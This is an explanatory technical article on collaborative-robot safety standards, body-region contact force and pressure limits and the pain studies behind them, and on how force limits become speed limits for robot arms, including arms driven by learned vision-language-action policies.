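# Contact forces and speeds of learned robot manipulation policies compared with collaborative-robot safety limits

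## What are collaborative-robot limits, and what is a learned manipulation policy?

In everyday usage, a collaborative robot, or cobot, is a robot arm that works beside people without a fence. Ordinary industrial arms can injure or kill, so factories have long kept people away from them with cages and light curtains. With cobots, engineers instead protect people by limiting how hard the robot may press or strike each part of the body and how close it may come to someone while it moves. International safety standards contain these limits and explain how to apply them.

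The limits were made for robots that repeat a program. In the last few years, it has become more common to control robots with neural networks, which compute the motion as they go from camera images and a written instruction, without a path written beforehand. Whether engineers can hold these robots to the same limits depends on details of both the limits and the networks.

### The application, not the robot, is collaborative

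The current standard, ISO 10218-2:2025, does not use the term "collaborative robot". BSI's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), the identical British edition, explains in its introduction that collaboration between people and robots depends on the application and not on the robot alone, so engineers can validate only an application as collaborative. A robot application includes the arm, its gripper or tool, the workpiece, the task program and the supporting machinery. A collaborative application is one that engineers have designed and validated so that people may share the space while the robot works.

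The wording changed because safety depends on how an arm is used, including what tool it holds. Even a gentle arm becomes dangerous with a blade in its gripper, and Jasmeet Singh of the technology company Infosys told Manufacturing Dive that such a robot is not truly collaborative without further safeguards. Somebody therefore has to assess the risks of each installation, even if the arm is sold as a cobot.

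Two protective methods matter most here. The first, power and force limiting (PFL), permits contact but keeps force and pressure below limits set for each body region. PFL covers two kinds of contact, quasi-static and transient. In quasi-static contact, the robot clamps or squeezes a body part that cannot move away, such as a hand pinned against a tabletop. Transient contact is a brief impact after which the body part can recoil, as when a passing robot arm knocks an elbow aside.

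Speed and separation monitoring (SSM) slows or stops the robot so that it does not reach a person while moving. Sensors track where people are, and the system keeps a protective distance that allows for the person's speed and for the time the robot needs to react and stop. (The standard also covers hand guiding, in which a person leads the arm directly, and a monitored standstill.)

Both methods depend on safety functions, which are monitored stops or limits built to a stated reliability. Engineers express that reliability as a performance level (PL) or a safety integrity level (SIL). A safety function can be built into the robot, into a separate protective device, or across both.

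### From ISO 10218 to ISO/TS 15066 and back

In 2006, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published Part 1 of ISO 10218, a safety standard, for companies that make robots. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) describes how ISO revised Part 1 in 2011 and added Part 2 for integrators, the firms that turn a robot arm into a working installation. The 2011 text of Part 2 listed four collaborative methods in one short clause, with almost no detail on how to carry them out and no numerical limit for contact force.

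In 2016, ISO/TS 15066 became the first technical specification, a document ranking below a full standard, to give force and pressure limits by body region, along with formulas for the separation distance. Integrators had to read it alongside ISO 10218 for nearly a decade, until the standard's 2025 revision. That revision took almost eight years and moved most of the specification's requirements into Part 2, according to The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025).

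ISO's catalogue still lists the older document, *Robots and robotic devices — Collaborative robots* (2016), as published, with the status "to be revised". Countries are adopting its replacement. European standards bodies must withdraw conflicting national standards by March 2027. The United States has its own version, ANSI/A3 R15.06-2025, which includes a third part, added by ANSI, the American standards institute, for companies that use robot cells.

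The 2025 text has normative parts, which anyone claiming to meet the standard must follow, and informative parts, which are guidance. The parts on collaborative applications divide as follows.

| Part of ISO 10218-2:2025 | Matter | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Clause 5.14.5 | Speed and separation monitoring | Normative |
| Clause 5.14.6 | Power and force limiting | Normative |
| Annex L | Calculation of the separation distance | Normative |
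| Annex M | Force and pressure limits by body region | Informative |
| Annex N | How to measure contact force and pressure | Informative |

The standard requires contact to be limited, but the numbers that most people mean by "the cobot limits" are only guidance. The distance formula for speed and separation monitoring (SSM) is a requirement. The distinction between requirements and guidance may matter less in practice than it seems to. Hartmann and colleagues point out that clause 5.14.6 refers to Annex M, and they regard the annex as essential for anyone setting the parameters of a force-limiting function. They also note that a normative clause on validation now requires integrators to measure contact forces and pressures, although the measuring procedure is only informative. The standard itself is voluntary, and in Europe following it is one accepted way to comply with machinery law.

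### Where the standard stops

ISO 10218 is a standard for workplaces. Its "industrial environment" is one that the public cannot enter freely, and the people allowed in are working adults. The catalogue page for ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025) sets out the exclusions. They include:

- consumer products for household use;
- service robots to which the public can have access;
- medical and healthcare uses;
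- military, law-enforcement, underwater and space uses;
- equipment for lifting or transporting people.

Part 2 also does not cover hazards that arise when the public or non-working adults have access, or the hazards of mobility when a manipulator is mounted on a mobile platform. The standard can therefore apply to the arms of a humanoid in a factory, but not to its walking.

These exclusions matter because several humanoid makers are aiming at homes. Figure, a Californian company, states that aim in *Introducing Helix 02*, which describes the model that drives its robots. In September 2026 it published results from 30 unfamiliar homes, where its robots tidied living rooms, folded towels and made beds. Salvador (2026) reports in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* that the robots completed the whole task in 56% of trials, compared with 9% for a model trained without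 Figure's dataset of human behaviour. Vargas (2026) describes another home humanoid, 1X's NEO, in *Home robots can already walk*. ISO 10218-2 does not cover either robot when it is used in a home.

Which standard does cover them is less settled. ISO 13482, first published in 2014, deals with service robots in personal and commercial use. The final draft of its second edition, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, bases some of its requirements on the conditions of physical contact between robot and human. Another ISO project, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, concerns machines that need active control to stay upright, so cutting their power can itself create a hazard. According to the proposal that started this project, hosted by MTA, a British manufacturing trade association, there is a gap between the existing standards because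 ISO 10218 omits the risks of mobility and ISO 13482 omits industrial sites. The new standard is still a committee draft, and it too excludes homes.

Designers of home robots can borrow the industrial limits, and ISO notes that the principles of ISO/TS 15066 can be useful in other areas of robotics. However, the operators covered by ISO 10218 are working adults, and a home may also contain a toddler or a frail older person.

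### What a learned policy puts out

In robotics, a policy is the rule that turns what a robot senses into what it does next. In a learned policy, that rule is a neural network that developers train on demonstrations (often recordings of a person steering the robot remotely) or by trial and error. A manipulation policy controls how a robot's arms and hands handle objects.

The learned policy that now gets the most attention is the vision-language-action (VLA) model, which takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot actions. Developers start with a model already trained on images and text from the web, then train it further on robot motion. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026) traces the term to the RT-2 model and finds that most recent VLA models have between 3 and 7 billion parameters. One of the best known, π0, learned from about 10,000 hours of robot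 data.

Kadam and Parsa describe such a policy as a probability distribution over short sequences of commands, given what the robot observes. In symbols, the policy $\pi$ draws $H$ commands together:

$$(a_1, \dots, a_H) \sim \pi(\,\cdot \mid o)$$

Here $o$ is the current observation, which consists of the camera images, the instruction and the robot's own state, such as its joint angles. The commands $a_1$ to $a_H$ form an action chunk, a short sequence of future motions that the policy issues at once. Each command is usually a position. For example, in the two-armed surgical system of *Trajectory Divergence Horizon Decision for Reliable Dual-Arm Surgical Subtask Manipulation* (2026), every action contains target positions for the arms and instruments. The network specifies where the arm should be, and the force of any contact also depends on other parts of the system.

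Chunking reduces the build-up of errors that occurs when a policy predicts one step at a time and feeds each small error into the next prediction. It also helps because many large networks compute only a few times a second, while a robot needs new targets tens of times a second to move smoothly, so each computation has to produce several targets. In the basic scheme, which *$\tau_0$-VLA* (2026) follows, the policy receives a new observation only after the robot has carried out the whole chunk. If a hand enters the scene halfway through a chunk, the remaining targets don't change.

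The chunk is not fully predictable either. Many current models generate it by flow matching, which starts from random noise and refines it step by step into a motion. The surgical system works this way. For a given observation and settings, the initial noise determines the chunk, so a different draw of noise can produce a different motion from the same scene.

### "Hand me the cup"

Many current robots run such a policy between two other layers. A planner above it, typically a language or vision-language model, breaks a request into steps. A motor controller below it drives the joints, often about 1,000 times a second. In *$\tau_0$-VLA*, the upper two layers are a high-level model that selects the subtask and a low-level policy that determines how to execute it.

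In plan-level review, a person approves the robot's planned steps before it moves. For example, if a person at a table types "hand me the cup", the planner receives the sentence and an image of the table and returns a short list of steps: pick up the cup, move it to the person, release it. The robot can then show the list and wait for approval.

*SHRIMP* (Schroder, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an interface that gives a good idea of what the reviewer sees. A language model writes plans for two Franka arms, which are common in research laboratories. The user can open and change each step, play the plan in a physics simulation and only then send it to the real arms. Thirty-five people tried the system on kitchen tasks, and it improved their sense of control and their view of what the robot would do. Each step has parameters such as which arm, object and pose (the gripper's position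 and orientation) to use. The only timing parameters set pauses, such as how long to wait or hold a pour, and no parameter sets a speed or a force. The software also checks each plan for misplaced grasps, collisions between the arms and collisions with objects in the scene, but none of these checks concerns a person.

SHRIMP then executes the plan with conventional motion software. In a robot with a learned policy, the approved step "pick up the cup" would instead become the policy's instruction. The policy combines this instruction with the current camera images and joint angles and outputs a chunk. The motor controller compares each target in the chunk, in order, with the measured joint positions and adjusts the motors to reduce the difference.

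Suppose a handover takes six seconds and the policy runs twice a second, issuing a chunk of 25 targets each time. After the person approves one plan, the policy issues 12 chunks, or 300 targets, and the motor controller completes 6,000 cycles. Any contact with the person's outstretched fingers happens during those six seconds, after the approval. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) treats safety at planning time, policy time and execution time separately, because a valid plan can still lead to unsafe actions or to contact errors from which the robot cannot recover.

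Real designs mostly make the reviewer's job harder. The plan can change after approval. In *Native Video-Action Pretraining for Generalizable Robot Control* (2026), the planner runs in the background about twice a second and the policy takes the latest subtask at the start of each chunk, so a person who wanted to approve every update would have to keep halting the robot. The policy may also depend on more than the plan. *Fast Plans, Faithful Actions* (2026) points out that the low-level network can usually also use the planner's internal representations of the images and the instruction, so ordinary training does not force it to follow the plan. That system's own plans contain more than a list of phrases would, because each waypoint includes a duration, which gives at least a rough idea of pace.

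Some robots produce no plan that a person could read and approve. A single-network model such as π0 converts images and an instruction directly into motion. Figure's robot has three layers, but the top layer passes its goals down as numerical codes. The middle layer turns those codes into joint targets 200 times a second, far faster than most VLA models, and the bottom layer runs 1,000 times a second. The bottom layer is also a neural network, trained in simulation to reproduce human movement, and by Figure's count it replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code.

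## How much force and pressure may a robot put on each part of the body?

Under the safety limits, a robot may press on a person's fingers with up to 140 newtons (N), roughly the weight of 14 kilograms, and on a cheek with up to 65 N. Each body region also has a limit on pressure, which is force divided by the area it acts on. A contact has to stay under both limits.

The values below come from *Collaborative robot systems* (2017), a design guide by DGUV, the umbrella association of Germany's statutory accident insurers. ISO/TS 15066 contains the same values, and *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli, 2026) confirms that ISO carried them unchanged into Annex M of the 2025 standard. Each pressure limit applies to a single point on the body, so most regions have a range of limits.

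| Body region | Quasi-static pressure (N/cm²) | Quasi-static force (N) | Transient force (N) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skull and forehead | 110–130 | 130 | not doubled |
| Face | 110 | 65 | not doubled |
| Neck (sides and nape) | 140–210 | 150 | 300 |
| Back and shoulders | 160–210 | 210 | 420 |
| Chest | 120–170 | 140 | 280 |
| Abdomen | 140 | 110 | 220 |
| Pelvis | 210 | 180 | 360 |
| Upper arms and elbows | 190–220 | 150 | 300 |
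| Lower arms and wrists | 180–190 | 160 | 320 |
| Hands and fingers | 190–300 | 140 | 280 |
| Thighs and knees | 220–250 | 220 | 440 |
| Lower legs | 210–220 | 130 | 260 |

The throat and eyes have no limit value because DGUV's guidance prohibits any robot contact with them. Most installations cannot tell which part of the body the robot is about to hit. Zanella and colleagues write that designers then use the limit for the most sensitive region, typically the face, so the 65 N limit applies even to contact with the hand.

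### Where the numbers come from

The force limits and the pressure limits have different origins, and they don't measure the same kind of harm.

The force limits are the older set and go back to BGIA (2009), a set of recommendations from the accident insurers' research institute, which surveyed the literature on injuries from external force. BGIA divided the body into 15 regions and chose limits that would keep any injury within grade 1, the mildest, of the Abbreviated Injury Scale used in trauma medicine. The limits allowed for bruising but not for bleeding wounds or fractures. BGIA presented them as "orientation values" that later research might change, but nine of the twelve force limits in the table are identical to its clamping forces, and the other three differ by 5 or 10 N.

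The pressure limits come from an experiment that DGUV commissioned at the University of Mainz and describes in *Human mechanical strain limits (pain thresholds)* (2015). The researchers held each body point still on a test bench while a device called an algometer pressed a small square plunger with rounded edges against it, increasing the load slowly and almost linearly. The subject pushed a button at the pain threshold, which DGUV's *Pain threshold map* defines as the moment when a growing feeling of pressure first becomes pain.

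In *Pressure pain thresholds*, Geissler, Letzel and colleagues tested 100 healthy people aged 18 to 66, of whom 57 were men and 40 were manual labourers. They measured the pain threshold at 29 sites on each person, three times per site, in random order. Ordinary algometers show only the total force or the average pressure, so the team added a film that recorded how the pressure was distributed under the plunger. The pressure had sharp local peaks over bone and was highest near the plunger's corners over muscle. Thresholds varied widely between people and were higher in men and manual labourers. The peak readings also varied within the same person at the forehead, breastbone, abdomen and spine, and the team advises caution about those sites.

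The standard sets the pressure limit for each site at the third quartile of the 100 thresholds measured there. About three quarters of the subjects had already felt the first pain by the time the pressure reached this limit, so a contact right at the limit will be slightly painful for most people.

The experiment also led to much higher pressure limits than BGIA's. The limit for the face rose from 20 to 110 N/cm², and the limit for the hand rose from 60 to between 190 and 300 N/cm². Some of the increase may come from measuring local peaks, which are higher than the average pressure under a plunger.

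### Why a brief impact gets twice the limit

Tissue can take more load for a moment than for a long time. ISO/TS 15066 treats a contact as transient if it lasts less than half a second, and for most of the body it then doubles both the force and pressure limits.

The factor of two comes from two older publications, a 1997 Japanese study of pain tolerance and a 2003 German paper on crushing points. According to DGUV, the literature indicates multipliers of at least two and usually more, so two seemed conservative enough until better research was done. There is no multiplier for the skull, forehead or face, because DGUV expects designers to keep the head out of the robot's reach. The limit for the cheek is therefore 65 N for both brief impacts and steady pushes.

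BGIA's limits for impacts to the limbs and trunk were stricter than today's. Its impact limits were only about 1.1 to 1.5 times its clamping limits. It allowed an impact of 180 N on the hand, compared with 280 N today, and 250 N on the thigh, compared with 440 N. Limits for the head have since become stricter, with the impact limit for the face falling from 90 to 65 N. There was little evidence to show whether the older or current limits were right. Fraunhofer IFF (2019), a German research institute for factory automation, searched the literature for impact studies that met its criteria, found only a few, and concluded that they could not supply the limits it wanted.

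A single accident can involve both kinds of contact. If a gripper comes down on a hand and pins it to the table, the first peak must not exceed 280 N, and within half a second the force has to fall below 140 N and stay there. A robot that stops and holds its position could meet the peak limit but still press too hard on the pinned hand afterward.

### How contact area decides which limit binds

If the pressure is even across the contact, the highest permissible force is the smaller of two numbers:

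$$F_{\text{allowed}} = \min(F_{\max},\; p_{\max} \cdot A)$$

Here $F_{\max}$ is the force limit for the region, $p_{\max}$ is the pressure limit at that point and $A$ is the contact area. For the back of the weaker hand, the limits are 140 N and 190 N/cm². Both are reached at the same force when the contact area is 140 ÷ 190 = 0.74 cm², about the size of a disc 1 cm across. The force limit is reached first if the area is larger than this, and the pressure limit if it is smaller.

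A padded gripper that touches the hand over 4 cm² may press with the full 140 N. A hard robot fingertip that touches over 0.2 cm², a spot 5 mm wide, may press with only 38 N. If the robot is holding a flat screwdriver with a tip of 6 by 1 mm, the limit drops to 11 N. The permissible force is even lower for real tools, because their edges concentrate the pressure. A learned policy that picks up whatever the instruction names can change the contact area, and therefore the permissible force, with each grasp.

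DGUV says that in factories, clamping of the hands and lower arms determines the design in most cases, and that the limiting factor is usually pressure from the edges of tools and workpieces.

Whether a robot meets the pressure limit can depend on the contact area assumed, as a calculation in *Acceptance of Industrial Collaborative Robots by People With Disabilities in Sheltered Workshops* shows. The researchers seated participants beside a KUKA arm with its torque capped at 25 newton-metres, which gives a force of about 31 N at a reach of 0.8 m. They assumed a contact area of 4 cm², which gives a pressure of 7.8 N/cm², and judged close cooperation safe because both figures were far below the limits for the face. The force would be acceptable, but the pressure stays under the limit of 110 N/cm² only if the contact area is larger than about 0.28 cm², and the corner of a workpiece could easily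 be smaller than that.

DGUV's account of the force limits does not support Zanella and colleagues' argument that a larger contact area should raise them. Zanella and colleagues read the tabulated forces as assuming a contact area of no more than 1 cm², so a designer who knows that the real area is larger could scale the force up. According to DGUV, however, the force limits came from injury literature, separately from the pressure limits, and are meant for broad or padded contacts, where the pressure is low but the push can still overload deeper tissue or knock someone over. A contact fails if it exceeds either limit, so padding can allow forces up to the force limit but not above it.

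A recent experiment suggests that the force limit matters even more for broad contacts than this simple picture implies. In *The influence of contact body size on superficial and deep tissue pain*, Lucas, Behrens and colleagues (2026) pressed square plungers 7, 14 and 24 mm wide against six places on the arms and hands of 11 men. At every site, the 14 mm plunger needed the most force to cause pain, even though the 24 mm plunger spread the force over a larger area. Just above the elbow, pain began on average at 20 N with the small plunger, 64 N with the medium one and 32 N with the large one. The large plunger therefore caused pain there at an average pressure (force divided by area) of only about 6 N/cm², compared with 32 N/cm² for the medium one.

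Lucas and colleagues did not expect this result and did not determine its cause. One possible explanation, from a report on earlier load tests (DGUV, 2019), is that either a few strong nerve signals or many weak ones can cause pain, and a wide contact sets off many weak ones. The study by Lucas and colleagues was small, and an experimenter raised the force by turning a crank, so the exact numbers are uncertain. If the pattern holds up, much of what researchers know about pain thresholds comes from the contact size that people tolerate best, because earlier studies, including the one at Mainz, used the 14 mm plunger.

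### What later experiments found

Only the pressure limits are pain thresholds, though people often describe the force limits that way too. A slow push at the force limit will usually hurt. In *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds*, a 2022 study of 40 men, pain began at average forces of 24 to 107 N across 29 body sites. Eleven of the twelve quasi-static force limits are higher, at 110 N or more. The maximum force the men could bear averaged 90 to 430 N, depending on the site, so the force of a clamp at the limit would fall between the onset of pain and the most they could bear.

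Researchers have measured pain thresholds for impacts by striking people. Park, Han and colleagues (2019), in *Assessment of pressure pain thresholds in collisions with collaborative robots*, tested 90 Korean men at 15 sites on the body. Han, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety*, then compared different shapes of impactor. They swung a pendulum of about 13 kg at 37 men aged 19 to 32, striking the deltoid muscle of the upper arm and the front of the thigh. The pendulum carried either an aluminium wedge with a 5 mm edge radius or a cylinder with a 40 mm radius, to imitate the surfaces of common robots. The men's limbs were free to recoil, as they would be in a workshop. The impact speed started at 0.8 m/s and rose by 0.1 m/s with each blow until the man reported pain or a sensation that lingered for more than 15 minutes, or until it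 reached 2 m/s.

The team fitted a curve to the results and took the third quartile, as the standard does for pressure. For the deltoid, this was 168 N with the wedge and 272 N with the cylinder, against a current transient limit of 300 N. For the thigh, it was 255 N and 311 N, against a limit of 440 N. With the wedge, three quarters of the men felt pain at little more than half the force the standard allows.

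Behrens, Pliske and colleagues (2022), in *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions*, tested impact and pinching on 112 people and found even lower values. Han and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to Behrens's team holding the body part still with straps and vacuum cushions and striking it with a smaller surface, a disc 30 mm across.

| Impact site | Current transient limit (N) | Han and colleagues, cylinder (N) | Han and colleagues, wedge (N) | Behrens and colleagues, disc (N) |
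|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deltoid | 300 | 272 | 168 | 115 |
| Thigh | 440 | 311 | 255 | 204 |

Behrens's impact values are below even the standard's clamping limits for the same regions, which are 150 and 220 N. The clamping limits therefore seem too high, at least if the aim is to avoid pain, and doubling them for impacts looks like the lesser problem. Han and colleagues note that people typically tolerate about twice as much force in an impact as in a pinch, so a factor of two is crude but roughly right on average.

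The wedge figures don't prove that the standard would have allowed those blows. A hard edge might have exceeded the pressure limit first, and Han and colleagues could not check, because their pressure film did not give reliable readings in such short impacts. What the results do show is that a force reading alone tells an engineer little about pain unless the shape of the contact is known. (Measuring both in a real installation is a separate problem, which comes up again with learned policies.)

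Behrens and colleagues call most of the limits in ISO/TS 15066 preliminary because they are based on unverified data from the literature. Better data now exist. Fraunhofer IFF (2021) reports that it used impact and pinching tests on over 100 people to calculate new limits for all 29 body points. DGUV's *Medical/biomechanical requirements* says the standards committees have these results and will consider them in the next revision. The 2025 edition kept the old table, so engineers who follow the standard today still use the 2016 limits.

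### Does pain come before injury?

The usual defence of the limits is that pain starts well before any damage. If so, a robot that causes only slight pain will not injure anyone, and limits near the pain threshold err on the safe side. Zanella and colleagues make this argument, and Park and colleagues designed their study on the same assumption.

Decent evidence suggests that healthy adults feel pain at lower forces than those that injure them. Lucas and colleagues cite an earlier finding by Behrens's group that injury takes about three times as much force as slight pain at the skin, but they add that researchers do not yet fully understand the relationship. In Han's pendulum tests, the blows continued until they hurt, and a dermatologist found reddened skin in two cases and no bruises.

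The defence is weaker for the force limits, which BGIA derived from injuries rather than pain. Multiplying the measured pain thresholds by three gives a rough estimate of the force at which injury starts. For the deltoid, Behrens's threshold of 115 N gives an estimate of about 345 N, compared with a transient limit of 300 N. For the thigh, the estimate is about 610 N and the limit is 440 N. The limits therefore probably prevent injury in people like the subjects, but the margin for the upper arm could be as small as 15%.

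Whether the limits protect other people is much less certain. The Mainz study included 43 women, but the studies by Park, Han and Lucas tested only men and excluded people with various illnesses. None of the studies tested children. Older people have lower pain thresholds than younger ones, and Lucas and colleagues cite research in which young women had lower thresholds than men of the same age. BGIA dealt with the problem by requiring that anyone at risk of a collision be healthy and that a plant physician confirm they were fit for the job. A family with a robot in the kitchen can't enforce a rule like that.

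Pain also works as a warning only if the person can act on it. Someone who bumps into a moving arm can pull away, but someone whose hand is caught under a gripper cannot, so DGUV requires a way to free a trapped person, such as a switch that releases the robot's brakes.

### Pinching and crushing by robot hands

All these experiments pressed or struck the body with one object from one side, but a robot hand can close around a person's finger and squeeze it from several sides at once. No standard yet covers pinching and crushing by multi-fingered hands, so designers have to use the general limits for hands and fingers.

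These limits matter more as robotic hands become more common. *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (Pei, 2026) finds that leading commercial hands are converging on 20 to 22 independently driven joints, and reports a market forecast of 70,000 hands shipped in 2026, up from about 19,000 in 2025. One research hand produces 34 N at a fingertip. That is a quarter of the force limit for a human hand, but over a contact of 0.1 cm², such as the edge of a hard fingertip, the pressure is 340 N/cm², more than any pressure limit in the table. Another hand is rated to carry 30 kg, which implies that its fingers together can support about 300 N, roughly twice what the standard allows on a clamped finger.

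The general limits also omit some ways a robot hand can hurt someone. The table has pressure values for the pad and end joint of the forefinger, the ball of the thumb, the palm and the back of the hand, but none for the sides of a finger, where two robot fingers would naturally pinch. It limits force and pressure but has no value for bending a finger backwards or twisting it, which can injure a joint without much pressure on the skin. Zanella and colleagues add that current standards barely cover sustained contact, such as carrying something together, in which moderate loads can strain tissue if they last or repeat. A robot hand that keeps hold of a person's hand during a handover would make this kind of contact.

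## How is a force limit turned into a speed limit?

Engineers can't set the force of a collision directly, because it depends on how fast the robot is moving when it touches the person, how much mass is behind the contact and how soft the body part is. Instead, they calculate a permitted speed from the permitted force. An informative annex of ISO/TS 15066 gives a formula for this, and the resulting speeds can be very low. For example, a common research arm that might touch someone's face may move at only about 15 cm per second.

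### Two masses and a spring

The formula treats a collision as one block running into another, with a spring between them. The first block is the robot, the second is the body part, and the spring is the flesh at the point of contact. The symbols are:

- $m_R$, the robot's effective mass, which is the mass it presents at the point and in the direction of contact;
- $m_H$, the effective mass of the body part;
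- $k$, the stiffness of the body part, in newtons per metre of compression;
- $v$, the speed of the robot relative to the body part just before contact;
- $F_{\max}$, the force limit for that body region.

The derivation here follows Zanella and colleagues, who fill in steps that the standard skips. Suppose the body part is at rest. As the spring compresses, the robot slows down and the body part speeds up, until both move at the same speed $v_*$. At that moment the spring is at its shortest and the force is at its peak. The total momentum has not changed, so

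$$m_R v = (m_R + m_H)\,v_*$$

The two blocks now have less kinetic energy than the robot had at the start. The difference has gone into the spring:

$$\tfrac{1}{2} m_R v^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}(m_R + m_H)\,v_*^2 = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mu v^2, \qquad \mu = \frac{m_R m_H}{m_R + m_H}$$

The quantity $\mu$ is called the reduced mass, and it is always smaller than either of the two masses. A spring that pushes back with force $F$ stores an energy of $F^2/2k$. Setting that equal to $\tfrac{1}{2}\mu v^2$, with the force at its limit, gives the highest permissible speed:

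$$v_{\max} = \frac{F_{\max}}{\sqrt{k}}\,\sqrt{\frac{1}{m_R} + \frac{1}{m_H}}$$

(Zanella and colleagues also print a version in terms of the stored energy, which does not follow from their other expressions. The force version above does.)

The speed limit is proportional to the force limit, so any error in the force limit produces a proportional error in the speed limit. Softer tissue and lighter masses allow higher speeds. The limit applies to the relative speed between the robot and the person, so the robot's own permitted speed is lower when the person is moving toward it.

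Researchers disagree about whether the formula is too strict. Benzi, Ferraguti and Secchi (2023), in *Energy Tank-based Control Framework for Satisfying the ISO/TS 15066 Constraint*, call the speed limit severely conservative, partly because the standard assumes a fully inelastic collision, in which the two bodies do not bounce apart. Zanella and colleagues reply that bouncing makes no difference, because the force peaks when the spring is shortest and any rebound comes later. They seem to be right, since the derivation doesn't depend on what happens after the peak. Benzi and colleagues have a stronger objection to the way the standard estimates the robot's mass.

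In *An energy-centric perspective on safety for physical human-robot interaction under ISO guidelines*, Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026) list the model's simplifications. It assumes a head-on impact at a single point with constant stiffness, and it ignores friction, shear, damping and changes in contact area. It also omits the robot's motors. In *Torque-sensorless control of a high-ratio, backdrivable Wolfrom-gearbox for safe human-centered robotics*, Borremans, Crispel and colleagues (2026) note that a controller that reacts quickly can lower the force, which the formula does not account for. A controller that keeps pushing can also raise the force, which matters most when the person is trapped.

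### A face and a Franka arm

Zanella and colleagues apply the formula to a Franka arm with no gripper, whose effective mass under the standard's rule is 5.545 kg. The face has a force limit of 65 N, a stiffness of 75 N/mm (75,000 N/m) and an effective mass of 4.4 kg, the mass of a head. DGUV lists the same force and stiffness, and Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi (2023), in *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066*, reproduce the standard's whole body model, including the masses. The reduced mass is 2.45 kg, so

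$$v_{\max} = \frac{65}{\sqrt{75{,}000 \times 2.45}} \approx 0.15 \text{ m/s}$$

If the head is against a wall, it cannot recoil. The model represents this by making $m_H$ infinite, so the term $1/m_H$ disappears and only the robot's mass remains:

$$v_{\max} = \frac{F_{\max}}{\sqrt{k\,m_R}} = \frac{65}{\sqrt{75{,}000 \times 5.545}} \approx 0.10 \text{ m/s}$$

At the force limit, the flesh compresses by less than a millimetre (65 ÷ 75 = 0.87 mm). If the head is free to move, the force in the model peaks about 9 milliseconds after first touch. The robot therefore has to be moving slowly enough before contact, because it cannot rely on detecting the contact and then stopping. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) explains that early systems stopped the arm when they detected a contact from changes in motor current, but they reacted too slowly to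 reduce the first peak by much.

### A free hand and a trapped hand

The hand is as stiff as the face, at 75 N/mm, but its effective mass is only 0.6 kg. Its force limit is 140 N in a clamp, doubled to 280 N for a brief impact. With the same Franka arm, a free hand allows

$$v_{\max} = \frac{280}{\sqrt{75{,}000}}\,\sqrt{\frac{1}{5.545} + \frac{1}{0.6}} \approx 1.4 \text{ m/s}$$

For a hand trapped against a table, the permitted speed is 140 ÷ √(75,000 × 5.545), or about 0.22 m/s. This is lower than the limit for a free hand by a factor of more than six. Halving the force limit accounts for a factor of two, and the remaining factor of 3.2 arises because the hand can't move.

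At 1.4 m/s the arm carries about 5.4 joules. A free hand is so light that the arm mostly knocks it out of the way, so only a tenth of that energy goes into squeezing the hand, whereas all of it does if the hand can't move. A hand that starts out free may not stay free, because by the time the force peaks it is moving at about 1.25 m/s, and there may be a table edge or a shelf behind it.

The two cases also respond very differently to a heavier robot. However heavy the robot is, the formula never takes the limit for a free hand below 280 ÷ √(75,000 × 0.6), or 1.3 m/s. A trapped hand has no such floor. The KUKA Cybertech, an ordinary industrial arm, weighs about 255 kg. If half of that counted as its effective mass, it could still strike a free hand at 1.3 m/s, but the limit for a trapped hand would be below 0.05 m/s. (This overstates the mass somewhat, because part of the weight is a base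 that does not move.)

The speed limit also depends on what the robot is holding. A 3 kg object lowers the Franka's limit for a clamped hand from 0.22 to 0.17 m/s and barely changes the limit for a free one. A sharp object has a much larger effect. With the screwdriver in the previous section, staying within the 11 N allowed on a clamped hand would require a speed below 0.02 m/s. This figure is rough because a narrow tip would sink in more easily than the stiffness of 75 N/mm implies, but a robot clearly needs a different speed limit when holding a screwdriver than when holding a sponge.

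Newer force limits would reduce the speeds further. IFA's *Conversion Table for Biomechanical Limit Values* (2022), a guide from the German insurers' research institute, gives a limit of 250 N for a brief impact on the back of the hand, measured on a device of the same stiffness. Using this value in the formula would lower the speed limit for a free hand from 1.4 to about 1.2 m/s.

### How heavy is the robot?

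The robot's effective mass is not its weight on a scale. When an arm hits something, some of its links are moving quickly and others hardly at all. The standard uses a simple approximation:

$$m_R = \frac{M}{2} + m_L$$

Here $M$ is the total mass of the moving parts and $m_L$ is the payload, including the gripper and whatever it holds. The final draft of the 2025 standard kept the approximation of half the robot's mass, according to *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments*.

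Even this rule can be hard to apply, because manufacturers often don't publish the masses of the moving parts. Kirschner, Mansfeld and colleagues (2022), in *ISO/TS 15066: How Different Interpretations Affect Risk Assessment*, looked for these masses for four commercial arms and found reliable manufacturer figures for only one, the UR10e. They calculated its effective mass as 10.9 kg. Svarny, Rozlivek and colleagues (2022), in *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces*, put the same arm's moving mass at about 30 kg, which gives an effective mass of 15 kg. Using 15 kg instead of 10.9 kg lowers the speed limit for a trapped hand by about 15%.

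A more exact method calculates the mass from the robot's posture and the direction of the impact:

$$m_u(q) = \left(u^{\top} J(q)\, M(q)^{-1} J(q)^{\top} u\right)^{-1}$$

In this expression, $q$ is the set of joint angles and $u$ is a unit vector in the direction of contact. $M(q)$ is now a matrix that describes how the arm's mass resists motion at each joint, and the Jacobian, $J(q)$, converts joint speeds into the speed of the contact point. How heavy the arm feels depends on the direction of the push. An outstretched arm feels light when its end is pushed sideways, because it swings away, and very heavy when its end is pushed straight toward the shoulder, because the joints can hardly give way.

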